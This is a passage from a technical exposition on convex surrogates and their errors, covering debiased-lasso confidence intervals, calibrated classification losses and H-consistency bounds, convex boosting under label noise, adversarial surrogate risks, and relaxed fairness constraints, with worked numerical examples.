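The first part is averaged noise. If the noise is normal and $\Theta$ depends only on the variables, this part is also normal, with a variance the analyst can estimate. The second part is a remainder that the analyst ignores when computing the interval. It is the product of the approximate inverse's error and the lasso's error, so it can be small even if neither error is negligible. If the analyst started from $\hat\beta = 0$ instead of the lasso estimate, the remainder would contain the true effects and could be arbitrarily large.

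A good $\Theta$ keeps every entry of $\Theta C - I$ to about $\sqrt{\log p/n}$. With $k$ true effects, the absolute errors of the lasso coefficients add up to about $k\sqrt{\log p/n}$. The remainder is therefore at most about $k\log p/n$, while the standard error is about $1/\sqrt n$. For the remainder to be negligible, we need

$$k \ll \frac{\sqrt n}{\log p}.$$

With 10,000 observations of 20,000 variables, the right side is about 10. The lasso's own estimates are accurate under a much weaker condition, $k \ll n/\log p$, whose right side is about 1010.

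### Three ways to build it

Zhang and Zhang build the correction one variable at a time. Least squares measures the effect of variable $j$ using the part of $x_j$ that the other variables cannot predict. When variables outnumber observations, the others can usually predict $x_j$ perfectly and nothing is left. Zhang and Zhang therefore predict $x_j$ from the other variables with a second lasso, whose penalty prevents a perfect fit. If $u_j$ is the residual of that regression, the corrected estimate is

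$$\hat b_j = \hat\beta_j + \frac{u_j^\top(y - X\hat\beta)}{u_j^\top x_j}.$$

A smaller penalty in the second lasso makes $u_j$ less correlated with the other variables, which reduces the remainder but usually increases the standard error. Neither quantity involves the outcome, so the analyst can compute both before choosing the penalty. Zhang and Zhang first bring the correlation below a target, then lower the penalty further until the standard error has risen by 25%.

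Van de Geer and colleagues derive essentially the same estimator from the lasso's optimality condition. They run the second lasso for every variable and assemble the results into the rows of $\Theta$. The 95% interval for coefficient $j$ is

$$\hat b_j \pm 1.96\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{(\Theta C\Theta^\top)_{jj}}{n}},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ estimates the standard deviation of the noise. They prove that the interval is valid uniformly over all sets of effects that are sparse enough. This avoids the problem that Leeb and Pötscher found in estimators that reliably identify zeros, since the debiased lasso doesn't try to identify them. The corrected estimate also has the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate can achieve in large samples. Their proof requires the rows of the true inverse correlation matrix to be sparse, which means that each variable depends directly on only a few others.

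Javanmard and Montanari (2013), in *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Regression*, remove that requirement. They point out that $\Theta$ doesn't have to be close to the true inverse. It only has to keep the remainder small, so they choose each row $m$ by solving a convex problem that controls the remainder directly:

$$\min_m\ m^\top C m \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert Cm - e_j\rVert_\infty \le \mu.$$

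Here $e_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The constraint limits every entry of row $j$ of $\Theta C - I$ to $\mu$, and the objective is proportional to the variance of the estimate. The interval formula and the limit on the number of true effects stay the same.

The correction can also help when the lasso misses a variable. Zhang and Zhang simulated 200 observations of 3000 variables, with seven large effects and many small ones. In one setting, the lasso underestimated the large effects by 0.30 on average, close to its $\lambda$ of 0.28. A lasso followed by a refit reduced this bias to 0.05, but its errors had a standard deviation of 0.20 because it sometimes missed a large effect. Correcting the refitted estimates lowered the bias to 0.02 and the standard deviation to 0.11. The 95% intervals for the large effects contained the true value 98% of the time.

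### Coverage in a small sample

Van de Geer and colleagues tested their intervals on 100 observations of 500 variables. Either 3 or 15 variables had true effects, drawn at random between 0 and 2 or between 0 and 4, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. In some settings every pair of variables had a correlation of 0.8. In others the correlation was 0.9 between neighbors and decreased with distance. The table gives the range of results for intervals that should contain the true effect 95% of the time.

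| True effects | Correlation | Coverage of true effects | Coverage of zero effects | Average length for true effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fades with distance | 84–95% | 95–96% | 0.79–0.93 |
| 3 | 0.8 for every pair | 87–90% | 95% | 0.76–0.82 |
| 15 | Fades with distance | 73–94% | 95–96% | 0.81–4.35 |
| 15 | 0.8 for every pair | 44–56% | 92–93% | 0.55–0.57 |

For this sample, $\sqrt n/\log p$ is 1.6, so even three effects exceed the theoretical limit. The intervals still worked fairly well with three effects but failed badly with 15 when all the variables were correlated. With fading correlation, coverage stayed near 94% when the 15 variables were scattered at random, but only because the intervals were several times longer.

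Almost all of the 500 variables have no effect, so averaging coverage over all of them would have hidden the failure. The failure showed up in tests based on the same estimates, which Van de Geer and colleagues adjusted so that the chance of any false discovery should be 5%. When 15 variables had effects and all pairs of variables were equally correlated, at least one false discovery occurred in 96% to 100% of runs.

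Valid intervals can also be too wide to be useful. On real data with 71 bacterial samples and 4088 genes, the debiased lasso found no gene with a statistically significant effect on vitamin B2 production after adjusting for the number of tests.

### When there are many true effects

If the number of true effects grows in proportion to the sample, $k\log p/\sqrt n$ grows without limit and the remainder is no longer negligible. It also has a predictable direction. Suppose that the variables are independent and normally distributed, so that the true inverse is the identity matrix, and that the lasso has selected exactly the $k$ true variables. As shown earlier, the lasso shrinks their coefficients by $\lambda C_S^{-1}s$, where $s$ contains their signs. Chance correlations in the sample make the average shrinkage about

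$$\frac{\lambda}{1 - k/n}$$

per coefficient. The correction with $\Theta = I$ adds back only $\lambda$. With 1000 observations and 200 true effects, the lasso shrinks each coefficient by $1.25\lambda$ on average, so the "debiased" estimate is still too small by $0.25\lambda$. Since $\lambda$ is several standard errors at any sample size, more data does not help if $k/n$ stays the same.

The remedy is to divide the correction by $1 - \hat k/n$, where $\hat k$ is the number of variables the lasso selected. Because $\hat k$ estimates the lasso's effective degrees of freedom, statisticians call this a degrees-of-freedom adjustment. Javanmard and Montanari had proposed it in other work, using an argument from statistical physics, and justified it for uncorrelated variables. *De-Biasing The Lasso With Degrees-of-Freedom Adjustment* (Bellec and Zhang, 2019) extended the theory to correlated variables.

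They consider weighted sums of coefficients as well as single coefficients. If the analyst knows the population correlations, the adjusted estimate works for any such sum, provided that $k\log(p/k)/n$ tends to zero. The unadjusted estimate fails for some sums once $k$ is well above $n^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. When all the true effects are added with their signs, the leftover biases accumulate while the noise partly cancels. With 4000 observations of 6000 variables and 120 true effects, the formula above leaves a bias of about 0.1 standard errors in each coefficient and slightly more than one standard error in the sum.

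Bellec and Zhang simulated this case and found that the estimates were clearly biased downward without the adjustment and that the adjustment removed the bias. The bias was statistically detectable even with 20 true effects. They also constructed an example with correlated variables in which the unadjusted estimate of a single coefficient was biased.

Their theorems do not cover strictly proportional growth, because $k\log(p/k)/n$ then stays above zero. In that case the interval's width also needs correcting, because the lasso's error no longer disappears as the sample grows, and chance correlations add part of that error to each corrected coefficient as noise.

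In practice the population correlations are usually unknown, which imposes a stricter limit. Bellec and Zhang recount a 2017 result by Tony Cai and Zijian Guo that when $k$ is much larger than $\sqrt n$, no method can guarantee valid intervals with lengths proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ for every set of effects and correlations. The adjusted estimate can allow many more true effects if we assume that the variable of interest depends directly on only a few others. The limit of $\sqrt n/\log p$ then only has to hold for the number of true effects or the number of nonzero entries in that variable's row of the inverse, whichever is smaller.

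### Recent extensions

Recent work mostly extends the method to other kinds of data. *Debiasing the Lasso under Weaker Tail Assumptions* (2026) proves that an interval for a single coefficient remains valid when extreme values are more common than earlier proofs allowed. The penalty in its theorem falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$ as the sample grows. *Linear Regression from 1-bit Quantized Data* (2026) applies the correction to data compressed to one bit per measurement. It still requires the number of true effects to be far smaller than $\sqrt n/\log p$.

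*Debiased Inference via Posterior Corrections for High-Dimensional Regression* (2025) develops a Bayesian version. It corrects the posterior distribution, which describes the uncertainty about the coefficients after seeing the data, and then takes the interval from it. *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* (2026) reviews Javanmard and Montanari's method and uses the corrected estimates to compute p-values, because a nonzero lasso coefficient does not by itself show statistical significance.

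### The model behind the correction

All these methods rely on an equation that links the data to the true effects. In the derivation above, replacing $y$ with $X\beta + \varepsilon$ turned the covariance left in the residual into a measure of the bias. Van de Geer and colleagues extend the method to logistic regression and other convex losses, replacing the correlation matrix with the curvature of the loss. That extension also needs assumptions about how the surrogate's solution responds to the penalty.

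If the equation is wrong, the corrected estimate can be precise but biased. Suppose an unrecorded variable has an effect of 2 on the outcome and a correlation of 0.5 with one recorded variable, but is unrelated to the others. If the recorded variables are uncorrelated with each other, the debiased estimate for that variable will be too high by 1 on average, and the interval will narrow around this wrong value as the sample grows. The correction removes the relaxation error caused by the L1 penalty, but the analyst can't detect the missing variable from the residuals. This way of undoing a surrogate's bias requires the analyst to know already how the surrogate's solution relates to the quantity of interest.

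## Classification: replacing the count of errors with a convex loss

Shrinkage makes a regression estimate wrong whenever it acts on a real effect. A classifier's prediction, however, depends only on the sign of the score, so a convex loss can distort the size of every score and still produce the fewest possible errors if the signs are right. Whether they are right depends on the shape of the loss and on which functions the model can represent.

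### Margin losses

The usual convex losses depend on the margin $m = yf(x)$. The table compares three of them with the 0-1 loss. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers into a weighted vote, minimizes the exponential loss.

| Margin $m$ | 0-1 loss | Hinge, $\max(0, 1-m)$ | Logistic, $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | Exponential, $e^{-m}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
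| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.31 | 2.72 |
| −20 | 1 | 21 | 20 | 485 million |

Unlike the 0-1 loss, all three convex losses penalize correct predictions that have a small margin. They also penalize a wrong prediction more heavily the more negative its margin is. One error at a margin of −20 adds about as much hinge loss as ten errors at a margin of −1, so accepting many small errors to avoid a few large ones can lower the total loss.

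### When a convex loss is calibrated

Suppose that the label of some input is positive with probability $\eta$. If the loss is $\phi$, a score of $\alpha$ at that input has the expected loss

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha).$$

Any score whose sign matches the more likely label minimizes the error rate at this input. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss calibrated if, whenever $\eta \neq 1/2$, restricting the score to zero or the wrong sign raises the lowest achievable expected loss.

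"Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds" proves that a convex loss $\phi$ is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. To see why these conditions are sufficient, let $C_\eta(\alpha)$ be the expected loss at score $\alpha$ when the positive label has probability $\eta$. Its slope at $\alpha = 0$ is $(2\eta-1)\,\phi'(0)$. If the positive label is more likely and $\phi'(0)$ is negative, this slope is negative, so the expected loss falls as the score becomes positive. Because $C_\eta$ is convex, no negative score can give a lower expected loss. Hinge, logistic and exponential loss all meet the conditions; the hinge loss has a kink, but it is at 1.

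A kink at zero does matter, even when the loss is convex and always decreasing. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to $e^{-2m}$ for negative margins and $e^{-m}$ for positive ones. When the probability $\eta$ of a positive label is between $1/3$ and $2/3$, the score that minimizes the expected loss is exactly zero, so an input whose label is positive 60% of the time gets the same score as one whose label is positive 40% of the time.

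Calibration guarantees the right sign at the minimum. In practice a fit only comes close to the minimum, so it is useful to know how many errors a given excess of surrogate loss allows. At an input where the likelier label has probability $(1+\theta)/2$, predicting the other label raises the error rate by $\theta$. For a calibrated convex loss, the cheapest way to avoid the correct sign is a score of zero, so the wrong prediction raises the expected surrogate loss by at least

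$$\psi(\theta) = \phi(0) - \min_\alpha C_{(1+\theta)/2}(\alpha).$$

Averaging over inputs gives the general bound. Let $L_{0\text{-}1}(f)$ be the error rate of $f$ and $L_\phi(f)$ its average surrogate loss, and let a star mark the lowest value that any function can reach. Then

$$\psi\big(L_{0\text{-}1}(f) - L_{0\text{-}1}^*\big) \le L_\phi(f) - L_\phi^*.$$

The hinge loss has $\psi(\theta) = \theta$, and the exponential loss has $\psi(\theta) = 1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$. A fit whose hinge loss is within 0.01 of the minimum therefore has an error rate within 1 percentage point of the best possible. With the exponential loss, the same excess allows a gap of up to 14 percentage points, and reducing this to 1.4 points requires an excess a hundred times smaller. Bartlett and colleagues show that no better bound holds for all distributions.

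The worst cases for the exponential loss are inputs whose labels are nearly a coin toss, where choosing the wrong sign changes the loss very little. Zhong proves that if the more likely label always has a probability of at least 70%, the excess error is at most about 4.8 times the excess exponential loss for fits close enough to the minimum. A drawback of the hinge loss is that its best score is $+1$ whether the positive label has a probability of 51% or 99%, whereas logistic and exponential scores can be converted back into probabilities. The same theory applies when the label records which of two answers a person preferred.

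These results compare $f$ with the best of all measurable functions, which include essentially every function. Such functions can score each input separately, so lowering the loss at one input never requires raising it at another. Real models share parameters between inputs, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### Ninety percent errors from a calibrated loss

Suppose a model with a single weight $w$ predicts the sign of $wx$. In 90% of cases, $x = 1$ and the label is $+1$. In the other 10%, $x = 20$ and the label is $-1$. Any positive $w$ misclassifies only the second group, for an error rate of 10%, while any negative $w$ misclassifies only the first, for an error rate of 90%.

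The average hinge loss is

$$0.9\max(0,\,1-w) + 0.1\max(0,\,1+20w).$$

Between $w=-0.05$ and $w=1$ this equals $1 + 1.1w$, so it rises with $w$. Below $-0.05$ the second term is zero and the first grows as $w$ decreases. The minimum is therefore at $w = -0.05$, where the loss is 0.945 and the error rate is 90%. At $w = 1$ the loss is 2.1, because every case in the small group has a margin of −20.

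Every other calibrated convex loss fails here too. The logistic loss is lowest at about $w=-0.06$ and the exponential loss at about $w=-0.04$. At $w=0$, the slope of the average loss is $\phi'(0)$ times the average of $yx$, which is $0.9 - 0.1\times 20 = -1.1$. Since $\phi'(0)$ is negative for any calibrated convex loss, the slope is positive. The loss therefore falls as $w$ becomes negative, and by convexity it is never lower at a positive $w$ than at $w=0$.

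More data makes the failure more likely. The hinge loss gives the right sign only if the group at $x=20$ makes up less than $1/21$ (4.8%) of the sample. This happens in about 2% of samples of 100 cases and almost never in samples of 1000. The error rate is the quantity of interest in this example, so the whole difference of 80 percentage points is relaxation error.

The labels contain no noise, and adding an intercept to the model solves the problem. The score $b + wx$ can then be $+1$ at $x=1$ and $-1$ at $x=20$, which makes both the hinge loss and the error rate zero.

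### How bad can it get?

An intercept does not protect linear classifiers in general. In an example from Ben-David and colleagues, most cases lie close to zero, with positive labels just to the right and negative labels just to the left. A small share lie at $-1$ and $+1$ with the labels reversed. As the main group moves closer to zero, its margins become too small to outweigh the distant cases. The minimizer of any calibrated convex loss then has the wrong sign and misclassifies the entire main group, even though the best classifier makes hardly any errors.

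To get a useful guarantee, Ben-David and colleagues assume that a good classifier exists with some room to spare. Inputs have length at most 1, and some linear classifier with weights of length at most $B$ achieves a margin of at least 1 on all but a share $\nu$ of the cases. A large $B$ means that the classes lie close together. Under this assumption, the hinge loss minimizer has an error rate below

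$$(B+1)\,\nu.$$

The good classifier has no hinge loss on cases with a margin of at least 1, and at most $B+1$ on the rest, so its average hinge loss is at most $(B+1)\nu$. The minimizer's average hinge loss can't be higher, and the hinge loss is never less than the 0-1 loss, so the minimizer's error rate is also at most $(B+1)\nu$.

Rescaling the one-weight example so that its inputs are 0.05 and 1 gives $B = 20$. The bound is then informative only if $\nu < 1/21$, the same threshold at which the hinge loss starts to choose the wrong sign.

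No convex loss can do much better. For every one of them, Ben-David and colleagues prove that some dataset leads to an error rate of at least

$$\min\left\{\frac{(B+1)\,\nu}{2},\ \frac12\right\},$$

so the hinge loss is within a factor of two of the best. The logistic loss behaves similarly for large $B$, but the worst case grows with the square of $B$ for the squared hinge loss and exponentially for the exponential loss. With $B=50$ and $\nu = 0.1\%$, hinge loss guarantees an error rate below 5.1%, whereas some datasets lead the exponential loss to at least 12.5%. All of these losses are calibrated, so calibration alone does not separate the safer ones from the riskier ones.

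### Random label noise

The failures so far involve a few distant cases whose labels don't fit the model. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, showed that purely random label errors can do similar damage. Their theorem covers convex losses that are smooth, never increase, have a negative slope at zero and approach zero for large margins, which includes the logistic and exponential losses but not the hinge loss.

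For any such loss and any noise rate between 0 and $1/2$, there is a dataset that a linear classifier separates with a margin, but if the labels are randomly flipped at that rate, minimizing the loss gives a classifier that is wrong on half of the original cases. Stopping early or limiting the L1 norm of the weights does not prevent this.

The dataset needs only three distinct points. Suppose all labels are positive, with a quarter of the cases at $(1, 0)$, half at $(0.02, -0.02)$ and a quarter at $(0.02, 0.1)$. The score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the weights $(1, 0)$ classify every case correctly. If 10% of the labels flip at random, the logistic loss is lowest at weights of about $(2.45,\ 9.27)$. The scores at the three points are 2.45, −0.14 and 0.98, so the half of the cases at $(0.02, -0.02)$ are misclassified.

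With 10% noise, the score that minimizes the logistic loss at any single point is $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2. A first weight of 2.2 gives this score at $(1,0)$ but scores of only 0.04 at the other two points. Raising those scores to 2.2 through the first weight would require a weight of 110, and the flipped cases at $(1,0)$ would then have margins of −110. Increasing the second weight instead leaves the scores at $(1,0)$ unchanged. Each unit adds 0.1 to the score at $(0.02, 0.1)$ and subtracts only 0.02 at the middle point, and the total loss keeps falling until the middle score has passed below zero. Without flipped labels, the first weight could grow until all three scores were large.

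Random flips do not affect every convex loss in this way. The "unhinged" loss $1-m$, which van Rooyen and colleagues proposed in 2015, is linear. If labels flip with probability $p<1/2$, the expected margin is multiplied by $1-2p$, so the best weights of a given length stay the same. But *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives a separable dataset on which minimizing this loss produces a classifier that is wrong half the time, even with clean labels. Because it is linear, raising the margin on a correct case lowers the loss as much as the same increase on a wrong one, so the easy cases can outweigh the difficult ones.

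### The loss or the model class

Many later papers cited the 2010 theorem as proof that convex losses fail under label noise. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, point out an apparent paradox. The logistic loss is proper, meaning that the true probabilities minimize it. If every label is positive and noise flips each with 10% probability, the true probability of a positive label is 90% everywhere, and a classifier that used it would classify all the clean data correctly. Minimizing the loss should produce this classifier, yet on Long and Servedio's data it produces one no more accurate than a coin toss.

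They attribute the failure to the linear model, which can't represent the answer, a score of 2.2 for every point, because it has no intercept. To test this, Mansour and colleagues designed a boosting algorithm that can train several kinds of model with the same losses. When it trained linear models on Long and Servedio's data, it failed as the theorem predicts. When it trained decision trees, its first step gave every point the same score, which was already the best possible prediction. It also reached this prediction with nearest-neighbor classifiers. The published version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), concludes that "losses or algorithms are neither to blame".

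That conclusion seems too strong. Minimizing the 0-1 loss over the same linear models would find weights that classify everything correctly, even with 10% of the labels flipped, because the noise adds equally to the error rate at every point. The failure therefore requires both the convex loss and the restricted class. In the 2022 version, Mansour and colleagues caution against attributing the failure entirely to the model.

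Enlarging the model class is often the easier change, since it keeps the training problem convex in the score. But with limited data, a richer model can fit the flipped labels. The results for trees and nearest neighbors don't address this risk, because they assume that the algorithm trains on the whole domain and never has to generalize to new inputs. People also still commonly choose linear models when they need to inspect the weights.

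### H-consistency bounds

Newer theory tries to build the hypothesis class into the guarantee. Let $\mathcal H$ be the class, and let $L^*(\mathcal H)$ be the lowest average loss that any function in it achieves. An H-consistency bound has the form

$$L_{0\text{-}1}(h) - L^*_{0\text{-}1}(\mathcal H) + M_{0\text{-}1}(\mathcal H) \;\le\; \Gamma\Big(L_\phi(h) - L^*_\phi(\mathcal H) + M_\phi(\mathcal H)\Big)$$

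for every $h$ in the class, where $\Gamma$ is an increasing function with $\Gamma(0)=0$. The extra terms are minimizability gaps. For a loss $\ell$, the gap is

$$M_\ell(\mathcal H) = L^*_\ell(\mathcal H) - \mathbb E_x\Big[\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathbb E\big[\ell(h,x,y)\mid x\big]\Big].$$

The second term is the average loss we could reach by choosing a different function from the class for each input. The gap is therefore the extra average loss from having to use one function for all inputs. It is zero for the class of all measurable functions, and the bound then reduces to the one by Bartlett and colleagues.

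The one-weight example shows how much the gap can contain. At each of the two inputs, some $w$ gives zero hinge loss and no errors, so the second term is zero for both losses. The gaps are then the best losses in the class, 0.945 for the hinge loss and 0.1 for the 0-1 loss. For the hinge loss $\Gamma(t) = t$, so at the hinge minimizer the bound reads

$$0.9 - 0.1 + 0.1 \;\le\; 0.945 - 0.945 + 0.945.$$

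The bound holds, but it allows an error rate of up to 94.5%. Perfectly minimizing the surrogate removes only the first difference on the right-hand side and leaves the gap unchanged. Zhong describes the gap as a property of the class and the distribution that "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize". An H-consistency bound is therefore reassuring only when there is some other reason to think the gap is small, for example because the model can come close to the best score at every input at once.

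For neural networks, Zhong derives explicit bounds for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let $\Lambda$ limit the sum of the absolute output weights and $B$ the size of the hidden bias. For the hinge loss,

$$\Gamma(t) = \frac{t}{\min(\Lambda B,\,1)}.$$

If $\Lambda B = 0.5$, the bound on the error is twice as large as it would be for an unrestricted network. This is because only the bias contributes to the score at the input $x=0$, so the score there can't exceed $\Lambda B$, and the hinge loss is lowest at a score of 1. The bound applies to whatever loss training reaches, but it does not show that gradient descent will reach a low loss.

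The shape of $\Gamma$ depends on the smoothness of the loss. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) proves that $\Gamma(t)$ grows like $\sqrt t$ near zero for smooth losses, the usual choice for neural networks, whereas it is linear for piecewise-linear losses. Since smooth losses all share this rate, the paper recommends choosing among them by their minimizability gaps.

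Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, found a way to combine smoothness with a linear bound. One of their losses is

$$\phi(m) = \begin{cases} 2 + e^{-1-m} & m < -1 \\ 2 - m & -1 \le m \le 1 \\ e^{1-m} & m > 1. \end{cases}$$

The pieces meet with equal slopes, so the loss has no kinks. It avoids the square-root rate because it is a straight line around zero, where the usual smooth losses curve. For binary classification, a classifier's excess error is at most its excess surrogate loss, gaps included, if the class can produce any score at each input. On a version of the CIFAR-10 image benchmark with corrupted labels, a multi-class loss of this kind outperformed the standard logistic loss by 2.6%. Better rates do not remove the distortion in a restricted class, though. The new loss is convex with a slope of −1 at zero, so minimizing it would also give a negative weight in the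 one-weight example.

A surrogate that works well with two classes may not work well with more. One natural extension of the hinge loss sums a hinge penalty over every wrong class. Zhong proves a negative result for this loss, but the corresponding sums of exponential or squared hinge losses do have H-consistency bounds.

### Robustness to small changes in the input

Convexity causes a further problem when a classifier has to withstand deliberate changes to its inputs. The adversarial 0-1 loss counts an error if some change of at most $\epsilon$ to the input makes the prediction wrong. The usual surrogate takes the highest value of $\phi(yf(x'))$ over all inputs $x'$ within that distance of the original.

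In adversarial classification, a convex surrogate can fail even when the model can represent every function. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives an example in which positive and negative cases are spread identically over a ball of radius $\epsilon$. A constant classifier is wrong half of the time, which is the best possible. A function that equals $-1/n$ at the center of the ball and $1/n$ everywhere else has a convex surrogate loss that approaches the minimum as $n$ grows. Yet an attacker can move any positive case to the center and any negative case away from it, so the classifier is wrong on every case.

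The difficulty comes from inputs whose two labels are equally likely. By convexity, the average of $\phi(\alpha)$ and $\phi(-\alpha)$ is at least $\phi(0)$, so a score of zero always minimizes the expected surrogate loss at such an input. This is harmless in ordinary classification, because both predictions are equally good there. Under attack, it lets the scores stay so close to zero that a tiny change in the function creates points where the score has the opposite sign.

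Zhong shows that, for linear models and one-hidden-layer networks, any bound that holds for all distributions must then allow an excess error of at least $1/2$, even when the excess convex surrogate loss is zero. The nonconvex $\rho$-margin loss $\min(1, \max(0, 1-m/\rho))$ avoids this limit. At an input whose two labels are equally likely, a score of $\rho$ has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 1 for a score of zero. Zhong proves linear H-consistency bounds for the adversarial version of this loss in both kinds of model.

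The negative result is about worst-case distributions, which Frank considers atypical. If the inputs have a probability density and the best robust classifier is essentially unique, minimizing a convex loss leads to the lowest adversarial error, and Frank derives bounds on how quickly this happens. Zhong likewise recovers linear bounds for the adversarial hinge loss when no input has label probabilities close to even. These conditions are plausible for many datasets but hard to check, since they depend on label probabilities that nobody observes.

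### Non-convex losses and what they cost

The $\rho$-margin loss never exceeds 1, so a single case can't outweigh many others. The sigmoid loss $1 - \tanh(km)$ has a similar shape without kinks and stays below 2. Bartlett and colleagues show that the sigmoid loss is calibrated with $\psi(\theta) = \theta$, the same transform as for the hinge loss.

In the one-weight example, the average sigmoid loss with $k=1$ approaches its lowest value, 0.2, as $w$ becomes large and positive, which is the correct sign and gives 10% errors. But the loss also has a local minimum at $w = -0.048$, where its value is 0.97. Gradient descent from $w=0$ ends up there because near zero the sigmoid loss is almost a straight line, with the same misleading slope as the convex losses. Starting from the hinge solution, $w = -0.05$, leads to the same place. The lasso was a good starting point for MCP because it had already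 found the right variable, but the convex solution is a bad one here because it has the wrong sign.

Boosting provides some evidence that the approach can work in practice. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) compares how the losses treat a mislabeled case with a margin far below zero. AdaBoost assigns it an exponentially large loss, while LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, assigns it one roughly equal to the size of the margin. LogitBoost is therefore more robust, but Long and Servedio's theorem still applies to it. On the classification problem that Long and Servedio had suggested, a booster with a non-convex loss was much more robust than either algorithm.

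*Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports further experiments that favor BrownBoost, an earlier non-convex algorithm by Yoav Freund. The user must set BrownBoost's parameters, and the paper offers only a heuristic for setting them automatically. The sigmoid and $\rho$-margin losses have the same problem in a simpler form. A large $k$ or a small $\rho$ approximates the 0-1 loss closely but gives most cases almost no gradient. A small $k$ makes the loss nearly straight over the range of typical scores, which restores the influence of distant cases.

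A bounded loss also has almost no slope for cases that the model gets badly wrong, so training treats a mislabeled case and a correctly labeled case from a small, poorly fitted group alike. In the one-weight example, the best bounded-loss solution misclassifies every case at $x = 20$, even though their labels are all correct. This minimizes the number of errors, but if those cases were a group of people, many users would reject the classifier. They might add a constraint on the group's error rate, but that is also a count that training usually replaces with a surrogate.

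## Fairness constraints: when the relaxed constraint holds and the real one fails

Fairness rules for classifiers usually compare rates between groups, such as the share of applicants accepted or the share of decisions that are wrong. One of the simplest rules, demographic parity, requires equal acceptance rates. If a classifier accepts every applicant whose score $f(x)$ is positive, the violation for groups A and B is the gap

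$$G = P(f(x)>0 \mid A) - P(f(x)>0 \mid B).$$

A college that wants a diverse intake might adopt this rule. A bank might prefer equality of opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among applicants who would repay their loans. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, give both examples and note that results for one rule often extend to the other.

### From acceptance rates to average scores

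A rate changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't use it directly. In 2017, Muhammad Bilal Zafar and co-authors proposed limiting the covariance between group membership and the score instead. Let $s_i$ be 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B, and let $\bar s$ be its average. The constraint is

$$\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (s_i-\bar s)\,f(x_i)\right| \le c.$$

If the groups have $N_A$ and $N_B$ members, then $s_i - \bar s$ equals $N_B/N$ in group A and $-N_A/N$ in group B. The covariance is therefore

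$$\frac{N_A N_B}{N^2}\,\big(\bar f_A - \bar f_B\big),$$

where $\bar f_A$ and $\bar f_B$ are the average scores. Limiting the covariance thus limits the difference in average scores. This is the same as replacing the yes-or-no indicator of acceptance with the raw score, which is called a linear relaxation.

The raw score is a crude substitute for the indicator, but it keeps the constraint convex when the score is linear in the parameters. The constraint limits the difference between two rates in both directions. Replacing each indicator with a hinge function would turn this into a difference of two convex functions, which is generally not convex. A difference of linear functions is linear, and therefore both convex and concave, so both limits are convex constraints.

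### Equal averages, unequal acceptance

Suppose four applicants in group A have scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four in group B have scores of 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both groups average zero, so the relaxed constraint holds even with $c = 0$. But the classifier accepts 75% of group A and 25% of group B.

Adding the same number to every score changes who is accepted but not the difference between the groups' average scores. With 2 added, the classifier accepts 75% of group A and all of group B, so the gap is now 25 points in B's favor. With 4 added, it accepts everyone. Lohaus and colleagues prove that the linear relaxation never depends on the intercept, the constant added to every score, although the acceptance rates do.

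The relaxed constraint can also exclude a fair classifier. *Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019) gives an example in which the acceptance rates are equal but the relaxed gap is 0.5.

With a flexible model, training can satisfy the relaxed constraint without changing any decisions. For example, two groups might each have 100 applicants, all with scores of 1 or −1. The classifier accepts 50 from group A and 20 from group B, so the average scores are 0 and −0.6. Raising the score of one accepted applicant in group B from 1 to 61 makes the averages equal, but the acceptance gap stays at 30 points. If that applicant's true label is positive, the hinge loss doesn't rise, because it is zero for every margin of 1 or more. A simple model can't do this as easily, since changing one score also changes many others.

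Lohaus and colleagues observed this effect on Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained classifiers that score people by their similarity to training examples, and varied the fairness limit and the regularization, which controls how flexible the classifier is. Tightening the limit reduced the true gap when the classifier was simpler, but had no effect when it was flexible. They explain that flexible models meet the relaxed constraint by altering a few scores, which barely changes the acceptance rates. On a Dutch census dataset, the linear relaxation similarly gave reasonable results with a linear classifier but failed with a more flexible one.

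Linear models can have extreme scores too. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, trained logistic classifiers on three datasets and counted the scores that were unusually far from the acceptance threshold. These made up 7.61% of cases in Adult, 5.12% in the criminal-justice dataset COMPAS and 0.82% in a bank marketing dataset, and nearly all were positive. A constraint on a language model's average safety cost has a related weakness, since the average may not show how often violations occur.

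Michele Donini and co-authors used a similar linear relaxation in 2018 and derived a condition under which the relaxed gap is close to the true one. Roughly, it requires the scores in each group to be close to $+1$ or $-1$ on average. Lohaus and colleagues point out that this condition is not convex, so Donini and co-authors checked it only after training, when an analyst can compute the true gap directly by counting acceptances.

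### Convex bounds from both sides

Zhang and colleagues tried to obtain a guarantee while keeping the problem convex. They rewrote the gap as the acceptance rate in group A plus the rejection rate in group B, minus one. This removes the subtraction between groups, so a convex function can bound the gap from above and a concave one can bound it from below. With hinge functions, the bounds are

$$U = \mathbb E_A[\max(0,1+f)] + \mathbb E_B[\max(0,1-f)] - 1,$$

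$$L = \mathbb E_A[\min(1,f)] + \mathbb E_B[\min(1,-f)] - 1.$$

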